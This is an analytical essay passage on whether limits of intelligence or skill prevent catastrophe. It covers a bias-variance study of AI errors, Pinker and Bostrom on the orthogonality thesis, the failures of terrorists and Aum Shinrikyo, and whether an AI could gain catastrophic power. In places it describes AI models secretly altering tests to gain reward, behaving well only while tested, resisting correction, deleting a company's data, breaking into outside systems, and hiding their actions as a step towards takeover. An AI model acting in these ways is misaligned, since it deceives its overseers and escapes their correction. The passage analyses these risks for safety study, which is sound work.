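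Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper with Sohl-Dickstein as senior author, tested this idea by splitting a model's errors into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the consistent part of the error and variance is the random part. Suppose a woman weighs 70 kilograms. A scale that always shows 73 has a bias of 3, so its squared error is 9, all of it from bias. A scale that randomly shows 67 half the time and 73 the other half is right on average, but its mean squared error is also 9, all of it from variance. If a third scale randomly shows 71 half the time and 75 the other half, its average reading is 73, so its squared bias is 9, its variance is 4 and its mean squared error is 13.

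The paper calls the random share of the total error-incoherence. Over a set of questions $q_i$ it is

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{Error}(q_i)}$$

which gives 0 for the first scale, 1 for the second and 4/13, or about 31 per cent, for the third.

Multiple-choice answers need a different measure of distance. On each attempt the model gives a set of probabilities $f$ for the options. Let $y$ give probability 1 to the correct option, and let $\bar f$ be the model's average answer, which comes from averaging the logarithms of its probabilities over many attempts and rescaling so that they add up to 1. Then

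$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\text{CE}(y,f)]}_{\text{Error}} = \underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f)}_{\text{Bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)]}_{\text{Variance}}$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving the correct option a low probability, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A model that keeps choosing the same wrong option has a high bias, and one that chooses a different option each time has a high variance.

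Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 attempts at each task. The tasks included difficult science questions, questions about general knowledge and AI safety, and software bugs for an agent to fix. They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models of different sizes, which let them study the effect of scale.

The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that was random. Difficulty might have explained this, since harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that were longer than usual for that question were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but a much larger share of their error was random.

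Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As the models grew, the random share of their error fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias, or systematic error, fell much faster than their variance, or random error.

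Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even when the model makes less random error. Suppose, with invented figures, that a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a large one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 3. Error-incoherence rises from 40 to 75 per cent, although variance falls from 4 to 3. The paper therefore shows that randomness sometimes makes up a larger share of the error in more capable models, not that those models are more erratic.

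If AI failures are mostly random, thousands of copies are less likely to cause a catastrophe by failing in the same way. Random errors are also easier to catch. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, so ten answers had about a tenth of the variance of one. However, averaging is impractical for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database. Hägele and colleagues accept this limit, and they expect some AI failures to resemble industrial accidents.

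The experiments used only models from the first half of 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. A more serious limit is that every task had a correct answer, and the researchers believed that the tasks measured what they wanted. When developers train a system towards the wrong target, the gap between that target and the one they intended adds another bias, which greater capability does not reduce. Hägele and colleagues worry that this bias could come to dominate as other errors shrink, but their data cannot settle how likely that is. When AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests in 2026, many of them worked together for some time towards something nobody had asked for.

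### Pinker's brilliant fool

Pinker rejects the idea that an AI could cause a catastrophe by very cleverly pursuing the wrong goal. In *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* published in Popular Science, he considers imagined cases of this. In one, a machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town because nobody mentioned the people living there. In another, a machine told to make paper clips turns everyone into paper clips.

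Pinker calls these stories self-refuting because each needs two unlikely combinations. People would have to be gifted enough to build an almost all-powerful machine and foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. The machine would have to be "so brilliant" that it could rewire human brains and "so imbecilic" that it misunderstood a simple request. He thinks that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence, so a machine that can't do these things is not very intelligent. In a passage in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he calls the paper-clip machine "artificially stupid".

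He was right about understanding language. He joked that only a robot in a television comedy would shoot the lamp when told to "Kill the light", and today's language models have no trouble with such requests. If the danger came only from machines taking instructions too literally, more intelligence would remove most of it.

The usual reply is that a system can understand what people want and still pursue something else. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the underlying principle the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind might not have enough memory for complicated goals.

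Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild ache on Wednesday. This seems irrational, but it need not make him worse at planning, and he might be very good at arranging to have his dental work on Tuesdays. David Hume argued that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, learning what people want would not make a machine want it too. Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's, because even if some beliefs can motivate, a machine might have stronger desires.

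A more familiar example is contraception. People desire sex because it helped their ancestors reproduce. Biologists understand this and still use contraceptives, as other people do. Knowing how the desire arose does not oblige them to have as many children as possible.

Suppose developers train a model to write working programs by rewarding it whenever a program passes their tests. The model can also earn the reward by secretly changing the tests. If it learns to aim at passing the tests by any means, it may be able to explain exactly what the developers wanted and change the tests anyway. The developers would have made an elementary mistake, but the model would not have misunderstood them. A more intelligent model with the same aim would be better at hiding what it had done.

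Pinker accepts much of this separation between intelligence and goals, and he uses it to argue that a clever machine need not want power. It might be as selfless as the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who cook themselves for people to eat. Bostrom uses the separation to argue that a clever machine need not be kind, which is compatible with Pinker's claim. David Deutsch opposes the separation more thoroughly than Pinker does, because he thinks a creative mind must be able to revise its values.

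Pinker and Bostrom mainly disagree about whether developers will succeed in giving powerful machines the right goals. The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle this, because it is only about which goals an intelligent machine could have, not which it is likely to have. The training that makes a model capable may also tend to make it helpful. But Bostrom argues that almost any final goal gives a system reason to keep running and to prevent changes to that goal, so a clever machine with the wrong goal might resist correction.

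Pinker relies on testing to catch such a machine, but a system that understood its testers could behave well until the tests were over. Bengio and colleagues list models' ability to recognise tests among the growing obstacles to evaluating them, and call such behaviour "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". Pinker's point about human folly is also weaker than it looks, because the people who design a system are often not the people who give it control. Anthropic's engineers built the model that deleted the PocketOS data, but other companies connected it to live systems and left out the safeguards.

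### Which failures more intelligence would cure

More intelligence would help most when a system misreads an instruction or fails to notice that a case is unusual. An intelligent agent at PocketOS would have realised that it was guessing, and would have checked the hosting company's documentation or asked someone. But if nobody had written down that the backups were on the same volume, the agent might still have deleted them. The operators at Chernobyl, similarly, could not have worked out that the shutdown button could raise the reactor's power.

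Greater intelligence would make random blunders rarer, but people may respond by delegating longer tasks. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious blunder at each step has about a 63 per cent chance of making at least one in 1,000 steps. If a better agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step, but people give it tasks of 10,000 steps, the chance of at least one serious blunder per task is still about 63 per cent.

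People may also check a system less carefully as it improves. Suppose a system gets 1 task in 100 wrong and its supervisors catch nine errors out of ten, so that 1 task in 1,000 does harm. A better system gets only 1 task in 500 wrong, but its supervisors have grown used to its success and catch only one error in ten. About 1 task in 556 then does harm, nearly twice the earlier rate. This is Artegall's problem with Talus, and the remedy is better supervision or tighter limits on what the system can do.

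Making a system more intelligent does not correct its goals. A weak system with the wrong goal will probably pursue it clumsily enough for its developers to notice and retrain the system. A stronger system could hide what it was doing for longer and do more of it.

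## The view that attackers lack the skill to cause a catastrophe

People can have harmful goals too, but an unskilled person who wants to do harm usually fails or gets caught. The claim that a lack of skill limits the harm human attackers can do is based on this pattern.

Pinker (2018) argues in *Enlightenment Now* that few people are both willing and able to make a biological or cyber weapon, and that only some of them would succeed in using it. He thinks most successful attacks would be a nuisance or a disaster that people recovered from, and only a "sliver of the sliver of the sliver" would end civilisation.

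Willingness and ability combine in a simple product:

$$\text{Expected number of capable attackers} = N \times p$$

where $N$ is the number of people willing to cause a catastrophe and $p$ is the share of them who are able to. Nobody knows either number, so the following figures are only an illustration. With 1,000 willing people, of whom 1 in 10,000 is able, the expected number of capable attackers is 0.1, which means roughly a 10 per cent chance that even one exists. If 1 in 100 is able, the expected number is 10, and it is almost certain that at least one exists.

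The limit claim is reassuring because it doesn't require everyone to be good, but it is fragile because $p$ might rise much faster than human nature changes. The security expert Bruce Schneier makes this objection in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?* (2017), which treats Pinker's optimism as a bet that moral progress will outpace the destructive power of the few most extreme people.

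Pinker himself had earlier explained why extreme attacks are less unlikely than they seem. The philosopher Émile Torres quotes the passage against him in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*. The longer a group plans, the more damage it can do, but the more chances it has to fail. Suppose that after $t$ years of planning the damage would be $e^{at}$ and the chance of success is $e^{-bt}$. An attack that does damage $x$ needs $t = \ln x / a$ years, so its chance of success is

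$$e^{-b \ln x / a} = x^{-b/a}$$

This is a power law, which falls much more slowly than a bell curve. If each extra year multiplies the damage by 10 and divides the chance of success by 10, a plot to kill a million people is 1,000 times less likely to succeed than a plot to kill a thousand. If the plotters were more skilled and each extra year divided their chance of success by about 3, the larger plot would be about 32 times less likely to succeed. Pinker concluded that a plot with a horrendous death toll was "within the realm of thinkable probabilities", but added that real data are too scattered at the extreme end to show how likely the worst cases are.

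The historical record has the same weakness. Pinker points out that nuclear terrorism has never happened, although experts have predicted it for forty years. The probability of forty years without an attack would have been about 13 per cent if the annual risk were 5 per cent, and about 67 per cent if it were 1 per cent. The record is therefore evidence against a high annual risk, but it hardly helps to distinguish a risk of 1 per cent from one of 1 in a million. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a reply to Pinker, raises a similar objection to his argument that biological weapons have played little part in war since a 1972 treaty banned them.

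### Incompetent terrorists

Failed attacks are better evidence about attackers' skill than attacks that never happened. Byman and Fair (2010) report in *Most Terrorists Lack Training, Expertise* that half of the Taliban's suicide bombers in Afghanistan killed only themselves. Some died before they set out, when a farewell hug from their comrades triggered the explosives. The bombers' success rate had not improved over five years and hundreds of attempts.

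More educated attackers in Western countries did little better. In 2007 a doctor and a doctoral student left two car bombs near a London nightclub. Paramedics noticed one, and a tow truck removed the other because the men had parked it illegally. The next day they tried to drive a burning car into Glasgow Airport but hit a security barrier, destroying only the car. The driver later died of his injuries. Byman and Fair conclude that such people lack operational know-how, which a university degree does not provide.

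The political scientist Michael Kenney came to a similar conclusion in *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2009), a report for the US Department of Justice. He finds basic errors even in the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the later bombings in Madrid and London, and calls the attackers determined and adaptable but "surprisingly careless" (extract in Schneier 2009, *How Smart Are Islamic Terrorists?*). One of Schneier's readers objected that the September hijackers had seized four planes out of four and hit their targets with three. Kenney and the reader can both be right, because a careless attack can still kill nearly 3,000 people if nobody notices the mistakes in time.

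In *Maybe Some Dumb Ones Are Left*, Saideman (2010) says he had wondered for years whether killing and arresting the stupid terrorists left the cleverer ones in charge. He took the bombers' unchanging success rate as evidence against this. But a suicide bomber cannot learn from his own attack, so any learning has to happen among the people who recruit and train him. RAND's *Knowing How Terrorist Groups Learn and Adapt Can Aid Counterterrorism Efforts* (2005) describes a study of organisational learning in five violent groups, including the Provisional IRA and Hezbollah.

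A commentary from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, argues that the United States is fortunate to have such weak enemies, since people expected nuclear attacks and got faulty car bombs. It adds that some terrorists are competent. It also notes that people used to explain the lack of another major attack by saying that al-Qaeda was biding its time. That explanation is hard to refute because it treats every failure as a sign of cunning.

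Widespread failure with car bombs may be weaker evidence than it seems that attackers lack the skill to cause a catastrophe. A weapon that could kill millions is much harder to make than a car bomb, but the people who bungle car bombs seldom attempt anything harder. The people who do attempt harder weapons may be different, with more money, education and patience.

### What Aum Shinrikyo managed to do

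Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the best test of that possibility. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war and came to believe that the cult had to start it. Kallenborn and Ackerman recount in *Existential Terrorism* (2023) that after losing a parliamentary election, the cult sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine to cause earthquakes.

The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and perhaps three times as many in Russia. Estimates of its wealth range from a few hundred million dollars to more than a billion. Its scientists included Seiichi Endo, who had been a graduate student in virology, and Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in organic chemistry. The Japanese police were reluctant to investigate a religious organisation, so the cult worked on its weapons for about five years with little interference.

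Much of what outsiders know about that work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, and his colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of whom were on death row.

NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the cult's biological weapons programme as the most extensive that any non-state group has run, and as a failure. Between 1990 and 1995 the cult tried several times to spread disease or poison in and around Tokyo, but these attempts are not known to have harmed anyone. The bacteria the cult released in the city in 1993 turned out to be harmless.

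The chemical programme got further. The cult built a factory to mass-produce nerve gas, but leaks and accidents disrupted the work, and it never reached full production. In June 1994 the cult used a smaller quantity in Matsumoto, where judges in a lawsuit against it were living, and killed eight people. Early the next year a newspaper reported traces of nerve gas near one of its compounds, and the cult destroyed most of its stock. Expecting a police raid, it then hurriedly made a new batch and released it on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

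Thirteen deaths were few for an organisation with so much money and such large ambitions. A month later, an American with one main accomplice killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb.

*Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes the failures to unchecked fantasy, the constraints of the cult's ideology, and a capricious leadership. Asahara valued loyalty more than expertise, and he kept the secret work among a few trusted followers instead of looking for experienced specialists. Endo, one of those followers, had trained with viruses, but the programme relied mostly on bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when he presented the study, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He thought people with suitable training could get further with chemical weapons by following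 written instructions.

Aum's scientists were not stupid, and the cult could buy almost anything it wanted. In this report's terms, it had enough control for a much worse attack but lacked a particular kind of knowledge. Its leader also repeatedly made bad decisions, and nobody dared to contradict him. More intelligent leadership might have helped the cult notice what knowledge it lacked.

Danzig and his colleagues did not find this record comforting. They compared the world's position to Russian roulette, in a line that CNAS (2011) quotes from a Washington Post column: "Many chambers in the gun prove to be harmless, but some chambers are loaded." Boing Boing (2012) remarked about the study that a group can seem comically inept and fail repeatedly, and still succeed because it keeps trying. An attacker with a 5 per cent chance of success at each attempt has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding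 at least once in 20 attempts, if nobody stops him first. Aum had time to make repeated attempts because it escaped police attention for so long.

### Tacit knowledge

The hands-on feel that Danzig mentioned is an example of tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not convey. Someone making bread for the first time can read in a recipe that the dough should be kneaded until it is elastic, but doesn't know how elastic dough feels. An experienced baker standing next to them can show them in a minute.

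Scientists also depend on tacit knowledge. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. Published articles described the design, but Collins found that every team that built a working laser had also been in contact with people who had already built one. Some teams failed even with that contact.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation, applies this idea to governments in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argues that building a biological weapon takes more than money, materials and documents, and that a programme's success depends largely on whether its managers let people work together long enough to build up skill and pass it on. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people over several decades. When it opened a new plant in Kazakhstan, it supplied written procedures and sent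 experienced staff from older plants, but the new plant still took several years to do what the older ones had done. Iraq's government-backed programme never got far beyond crude results, partly because its scientists worked in fear and had little reason to share what they knew or admit mistakes.

Secrecy causes much of the difficulty. A hidden programme divides its work among small groups so that no one person can give everything away, but this also stops them from learning from each other. A terrorist group faces the same trade-off with far fewer people. It also can't turn to outside experts for help, since they would probably report it.

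Kenney makes a related distinction between abstract knowledge, which people can write down, and practical knowledge, which they get from experience. He argues that the internet gives terrorists plenty of abstract knowledge but little practical knowledge. This helps explain why a doctor and a doctoral student who knew a good deal of science still bungled three car bombs.

Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence may overstate how much attackers' lack of skill protects us, because an army wants a weapon that it can store for years and use reliably, while a terrorist may be satisfied with less. But a weapon that could kill millions is far beyond anything Aum achieved, so the comparison between armies and terrorists does not clearly favour either side.

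A more serious worry is deskilling, in which better tools and ready-made services replace skills that people used to need. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe an annual international competition in which teams of school pupils and undergraduates do genetic engineering that only experts in advanced laboratories could have done a few years earlier. Pinker claims that perfecting a dangerous germ would require "Nazi-like experiments" on people. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow* replies with the example of scientists in Canada who recreated the extinct horsepox virus for about $100,000. Those scientists were experienced virologists in a well-equipped laboratory, so their work shows that experts can do more for less money but doesn't show that beginners can do it at all. Kallenborn and Ackerman report that experts disagree about how quickly the remaining obstacles will be overcome, and researchers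 have begun running trials to test whether AI systems can help novices get past them.

Deskilling would also increase the number of people who could cause a disaster by accident. Torres (2016), in *Who Would Destroy the World?*, imagines 500 people who each have access to a "doomsday button" and a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by mistake in a decade. The chance that at least one of them presses it is about 99 per cent.

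### Lack of skill, motive or opportunity

Attacks that kill millions could be rare because the people who want them lack skill, because hardly anyone wants them, or because police, informers and locked doors stop those who try. Pinker's series of proportions includes all three explanations, but only lack of skill supports the claim that too little intelligence prevents catastrophes.

The evidence should look different depending on whether attackers mainly lack skill, motive or opportunity. If they lack skill, there should be many serious attempts that failed for technical reasons. If they lack motive, there should be few attempts of any kind. If they lack opportunity, there should be many arrests and abandoned plots. Ordinary terrorism has produced plenty of bungled attacks and arrests, but there are very few known attempts to kill on a global scale, so lack of motive is probably a large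 part of the explanation for those.

Most terrorists have reasons not to want such a catastrophe. Torres notes that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by destroying the human race, and that even a government as hostile as North Korea's would lose by causing a nuclear winter. Kallenborn and Ackerman think a handful of the world's eight billion people will almost certainly want to exterminate humanity, but that at present, at least, it would take several people working together. A lone misanthrope would have to find others who shared his aim, and few ideologies could unite a group around it.

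In the early 1970s, two teenage students in Chicago founded a group called RISE. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, the group planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small number of enlightened people. Some of the people they recruited went to the police, and the plot ended before anyone was hurt. The founders may also have lacked the skill to carry it out, but they failed first because they had trouble finding loyal accomplices.

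Attackers' skill also depends partly on their opportunity to train. When Mother Jones asked in *Are Terrorists Dumb?* (2010) whether pressure from the US government was causing terrorists' mistakes, Bruce Hoffman, a historian of terrorism, replied that two recent failed attacks, on an airliner and in Times Square, had both been rushed. In each case, a group had met someone with convenient access to the United States and hastily prepared him. By contrast, Mohamed Atta, who led the September 2001 hijackers, had trained for months in Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda then had a safe haven. Some apparent incompetence is therefore a result of good policing, and the same people might become more competent if the policing got worse.

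This affects how much protection would remain if skill became easier to acquire. If the share of willing people who have the skill rises 100-fold, so does the expected number of capable attackers, however many people are willing. In the earlier illustration, with 1,000 willing people, the number rises from 0.1 to 10. If lack of motive leaves only ten people willing, it rises from 0.001 to 0.1. If the police would also stop nine out of ten capable attackers, only 0.01 would remain. Lack of motive and opportunity can therefore keep the danger small even if lack of skill no longer does, but much more of the protection would then depend on them.

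### Whether willing people are unskilled

In the product, $p$ is the share of people willing to cause a catastrophe who are also able to. An estimate of $p$ based on the skills of the general public or of typical terrorists will be too low if the willing are unusually well trained.

For *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog collected biographies of several hundred Islamist extremists from Muslim countries and found that a large share had been to university. About 45 per cent of those whose subject was known had studied engineering, far more than the subject's popularity would predict. Gambetta and Hertog found little evidence that the groups had recruited engineers for their technical skills. They suggest instead that many engineers were frustrated because their countries offered them few suitable jobs, and that extreme right-wing movements appeal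 to people who want order and certainty.

Their sample may exaggerate how educated extremists are, because leaders and educated people are more likely to leave a biography behind. Engineers also have no special skill in growing microbes, and the Glasgow attack illustrates how little an advanced education may help. Still, the findings undermine the idea that only ignorant people become terrorists.

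A small number of trained people could greatly increase the expected number of capable attackers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 50 of the 1,000 willing people have relevant scientific training and that 1 in 100 of them can cause a catastrophe, compared with 1 in 10,000 of the other 950. The expected number of capable attackers is then $0.5 + 0.095$, or about 0.6. This is about six times the number for an untrained group of the same size, and the trained 5 per cent account for more than four-fifths of the total.

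Torres asks who would press a doomsday button that anyone could reach. Someone who wanted to cause human extinction would have to be willing to die and want everyone else to die too. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) sorts the possible agents into five types: superintelligent machines, individuals or groups with idiosyncratic motives, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states.

The types of human attacker differ in motive and skill. States have the most skill, but they generally want to survive. Torres's examples of people with idiosyncratic motives include the two students who murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999. They were willing to kill and to die, but their largest bombs, which might have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria, did not explode. Among religious groups, Aum wanted a world war but expected its own members to survive, while the 39 members of the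 Heaven's Gate cult killed only themselves. Torres found no notable group that had sought both mass killing and the deaths of its own members.

Radical environmentalists are a more troubling case for the view that attackers lack the necessary skill. Most environmental movements are peaceful, and many people who think the Earth would be better off without humans reject violence. But Torres cites research that found that the largest group within the Earth Liberation Front, a movement known for sabotage, consisted of well-educated men who were comfortable with technology. If one of them came to want human extinction, he might already have some of the training needed to attempt it.

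However, someone who would press a button to kill everyone in a murderous rage may be unable to persevere with the years of careful work needed to build a weapon, and someone who can persevere has many chances to change his mind. The traits that make people want to kill everyone may also make them bad colleagues. Willing people could therefore be less competent than average, which would make the danger smaller than an estimate that multiplies the number of willing people by the share of all people who are capable. There are too few cases to tell which effect is stronger.

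At least one skilled scientist seems to have carried out a biological attack. In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years at an army laboratory. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and a US National Academy of Sciences review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had the practical experience and access that Aum had lacked. But the sender told readers to take penicillin in some of the letters, so the aim was probably not to kill as many people as possible.

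## The view that intelligence alone cannot give an AI catastrophic power

An AI system could know more microbiology than the scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters and still have no laboratory, hands or money. Several writers conclude that even a superintelligence could not cause a catastrophe without such things, and that people would have many chances to stop it from succeeding. Better models would not refute this version of the limit claim, because it does not depend on the mistakes that today's models make.

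### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people should worry less about an AI system's capability than about its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. A system that can plan a bank transfer perfectly has no power over anyone's money until somebody connects it to an account. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want developers to restrict what systems can reach, using familiar methods such as access controls, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. They also point out that people owe most of their power to technology rather than biology.

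Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, illustrates this last point with two imaginary people. Alice, a Stone Age genius, may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob, an average American of this century, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob relies on what other people have discovered over thousands of years, and on banks and telephones that let him deal with millions of strangers. Grace thinks a machine only as clever as one person would get almost nothing from its cleverness alone. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them.

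Grace concedes that an AI could probably absorb humanity's written knowledge better than any person, and that AI systems may coordinate better than people. A developer can also run many copies of a model, and a hundred thousand copies would be more like the Manhattan Project than like a single von Neumann. But she argues that power also depends on being hired, paid, trusted and allowed to own things, and people may refuse AI systems all of these.

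Some of her other evidence is weaker. She notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, and that elephants do not rule over gnats. But the income comparison covers a narrow range of intelligence. Humans differ far more from chimpanzees than from each other, and that larger difference is why humans have power over chimpanzees.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, split power into more parts:

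$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{effective}} = F(c, a, r, d, k; \eta)$$

Here $c$ is cognitive capability, $a$ is autonomy, $r$ is access to resources, $d$ is the authority that people have delegated, $k$ is coordination with other systems and organisations, and $\eta$ is the surrounding institutions and safeguards. The function $F$ is unspecified, so the formula is a checklist and can't be used for calculations. It shows why a high score on a reasoning test is weak evidence of danger by itself.

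However, intelligence and power are easiest to separate when an AI system first starts running. An intelligent system might later earn money, find a stolen password or persuade someone to give it access. Much of the disagreement about this view is therefore about how easily an AI could turn intelligence into power.

### An AI that depends on people

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, emphasises how much AI depends on people. They argue that one species has driven another extinct in three ways: competing with it for resources, hunting or consuming too much of it, or changing its environment. They think none of these fits AI. AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and cables. It can't physically hunt anyone. People also decide how many data centres to build, and so how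 much AI affects the climate.

A superintelligence would presumably want to keep humanity alive because it would need miners, power-station workers and chip factories. It could do without people only if the whole economy were automated, from mines to shipping. Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time because robots improve much more slowly than software, which developers can copy almost instantly. People could also intervene at each major step.

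Their essay disputes the common belief that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. Their example is the late Devonian period, when the spread of plants is thought to have changed the atmosphere and helped kill three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. This shows that a species can cause a mass extinction without intelligence, but it does not show that great intelligence is harmless.

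The argument from dependence has other gaps. It assumes that the AI plans carefully and wants to keep running, but a system that made a mistake, or had a goal it could achieve in a week, might not be restrained by needing electricity next year. Dependence also gives an AI a reason to preserve only the people it needs, and it could keep them under its control, as farmers do with cattle. An attack that killed a million people would leave almost all of the world's power stations and chip factories running, so dependence protects people much better against extinction than against a smaller catastrophe.

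Robots may become available sooner than the essay suggests. Another paper, from the American research organisation RAND, warns that a software update could make millions of robots serve AI-enabled adversaries, though it expects the robots' benefits to outweigh the risks in most settings. If people buy those robots to clean warehouses and care for the elderly, an AI would not have to build its own. The purchases would also be poor points at which to stop an AI, because each one would look sensible to the buyer.

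Richards and colleagues accept that an AI system connected to nuclear weapons could kill millions by accident, and they think a flawed system of limited intelligence is more likely to do this than a superintelligence. They therefore hold both the cause claim and the limit claim. They deny only that extinction by a rogue superintelligence deserves the same priority as pandemics or nuclear war.

### What an AI would need to kill everyone

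In 2025 RAND published a study of whether an AI could cause human extinction. Its lead author, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. Vermeer, working with an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They did not consider whether an AI would want to kill everyone.

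They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to wipe out humanity, even if an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and too scattered, and the warheads could not irradiate all the usable farmland. Engineered pandemics were a more plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too. Ordinary climate change would also leave survivors. But a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if an AI could get people to produce them without the world noticing.

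Vermeer's team found four things that an AI would need in every case:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing.
4. It would have to keep working after society had collapsed, with nobody left to maintain it.

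The four conditions are not independent, because an AI that was very good at persuasion would be more likely to gain control of chemical plants and to arrange for its own maintenance. If each condition had a 10 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000. If success at persuasion raised the chances of the second and fourth conditions to 50 per cent each, the chance of all four would be 1 in 400. These figures are only illustrative, and Vermeer gives no probability. He thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four abilities, perhaps by accident.

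The study is good evidence that extinction is difficult to cause, but it gives little reason to think that lesser catastrophes are. Vermeer's nuclear scenario might kill billions, but it counts as a failure for the AI because some people survive. The study also leaves out existential catastrophes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

A comment on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, describes what could follow such a loss of control. An AI that already ruled a population could order some people to kill the others, as human governments have done in genocides. It would also have no need to hurry, so communities that had isolated themselves would gain only time. This makes the third and fourth conditions easier to meet, but the comment assumes that the AI has already taken over and does not explain how it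 would do so.

### Limits on prediction

To take over, an AI would have to make plans that worked, and some things are unpredictable however intelligent the planner is. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) bases this argument on chaos theory. In a chaotic system, a tiny uncertainty grows exponentially until a forecast is useless. After about ten days, detailed weather simulations do worse than guessing from past records for the same place.

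Pinball is a simpler case. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a round bumper. If a player knew where the ball was to within the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre, the uncertainty after 12 bounces would be over two centimetres, about the size of a bumper. Better measurement hardly helps, because making the initial uncertainty 100 times smaller extends the prediction by fewer than three bounces.

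Heninger and Johnson think chaos may also affect human behaviour. Single neurons and small groups of neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows whether this makes the behaviour of a whole person unpredictable. If it does, even a superintelligence would find it hard to control someone precisely for long.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that these limits are real but would not stop an AI from outsmarting humanity. A comment on the LessWrong copy of Heninger and Johnson's post explains that a planner can get round them by choosing plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things. Good pinball players do this by keeping the ball away from the bumpers and aiming for the parts of the table where they know what it will do. A fraudster who sends a million emails cannot predict which recipients will answer, but may have a good idea of how many will. Heninger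 and Johnson agree that people can often predict the statistics of simple chaotic systems, though in more complicated ones even the statistics may change unpredictably.

An AI that competes with people also only has to be better than people, who face the same limits. According to the wiki of AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger and Johnson's post, a superintelligence would have only a small advantage if people with ordinary AI tools are already close to the best possible performance at many important skills, but a serious one if they are far from it. Grace notes that no machine can beat a careful person at noughts and crosses, but that people do arithmetic so inefficiently that calculators easily outdo them. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), a survey of research on human expertise, finds real limits to prediction but suggests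 that AI could still improve substantially on human thinking.

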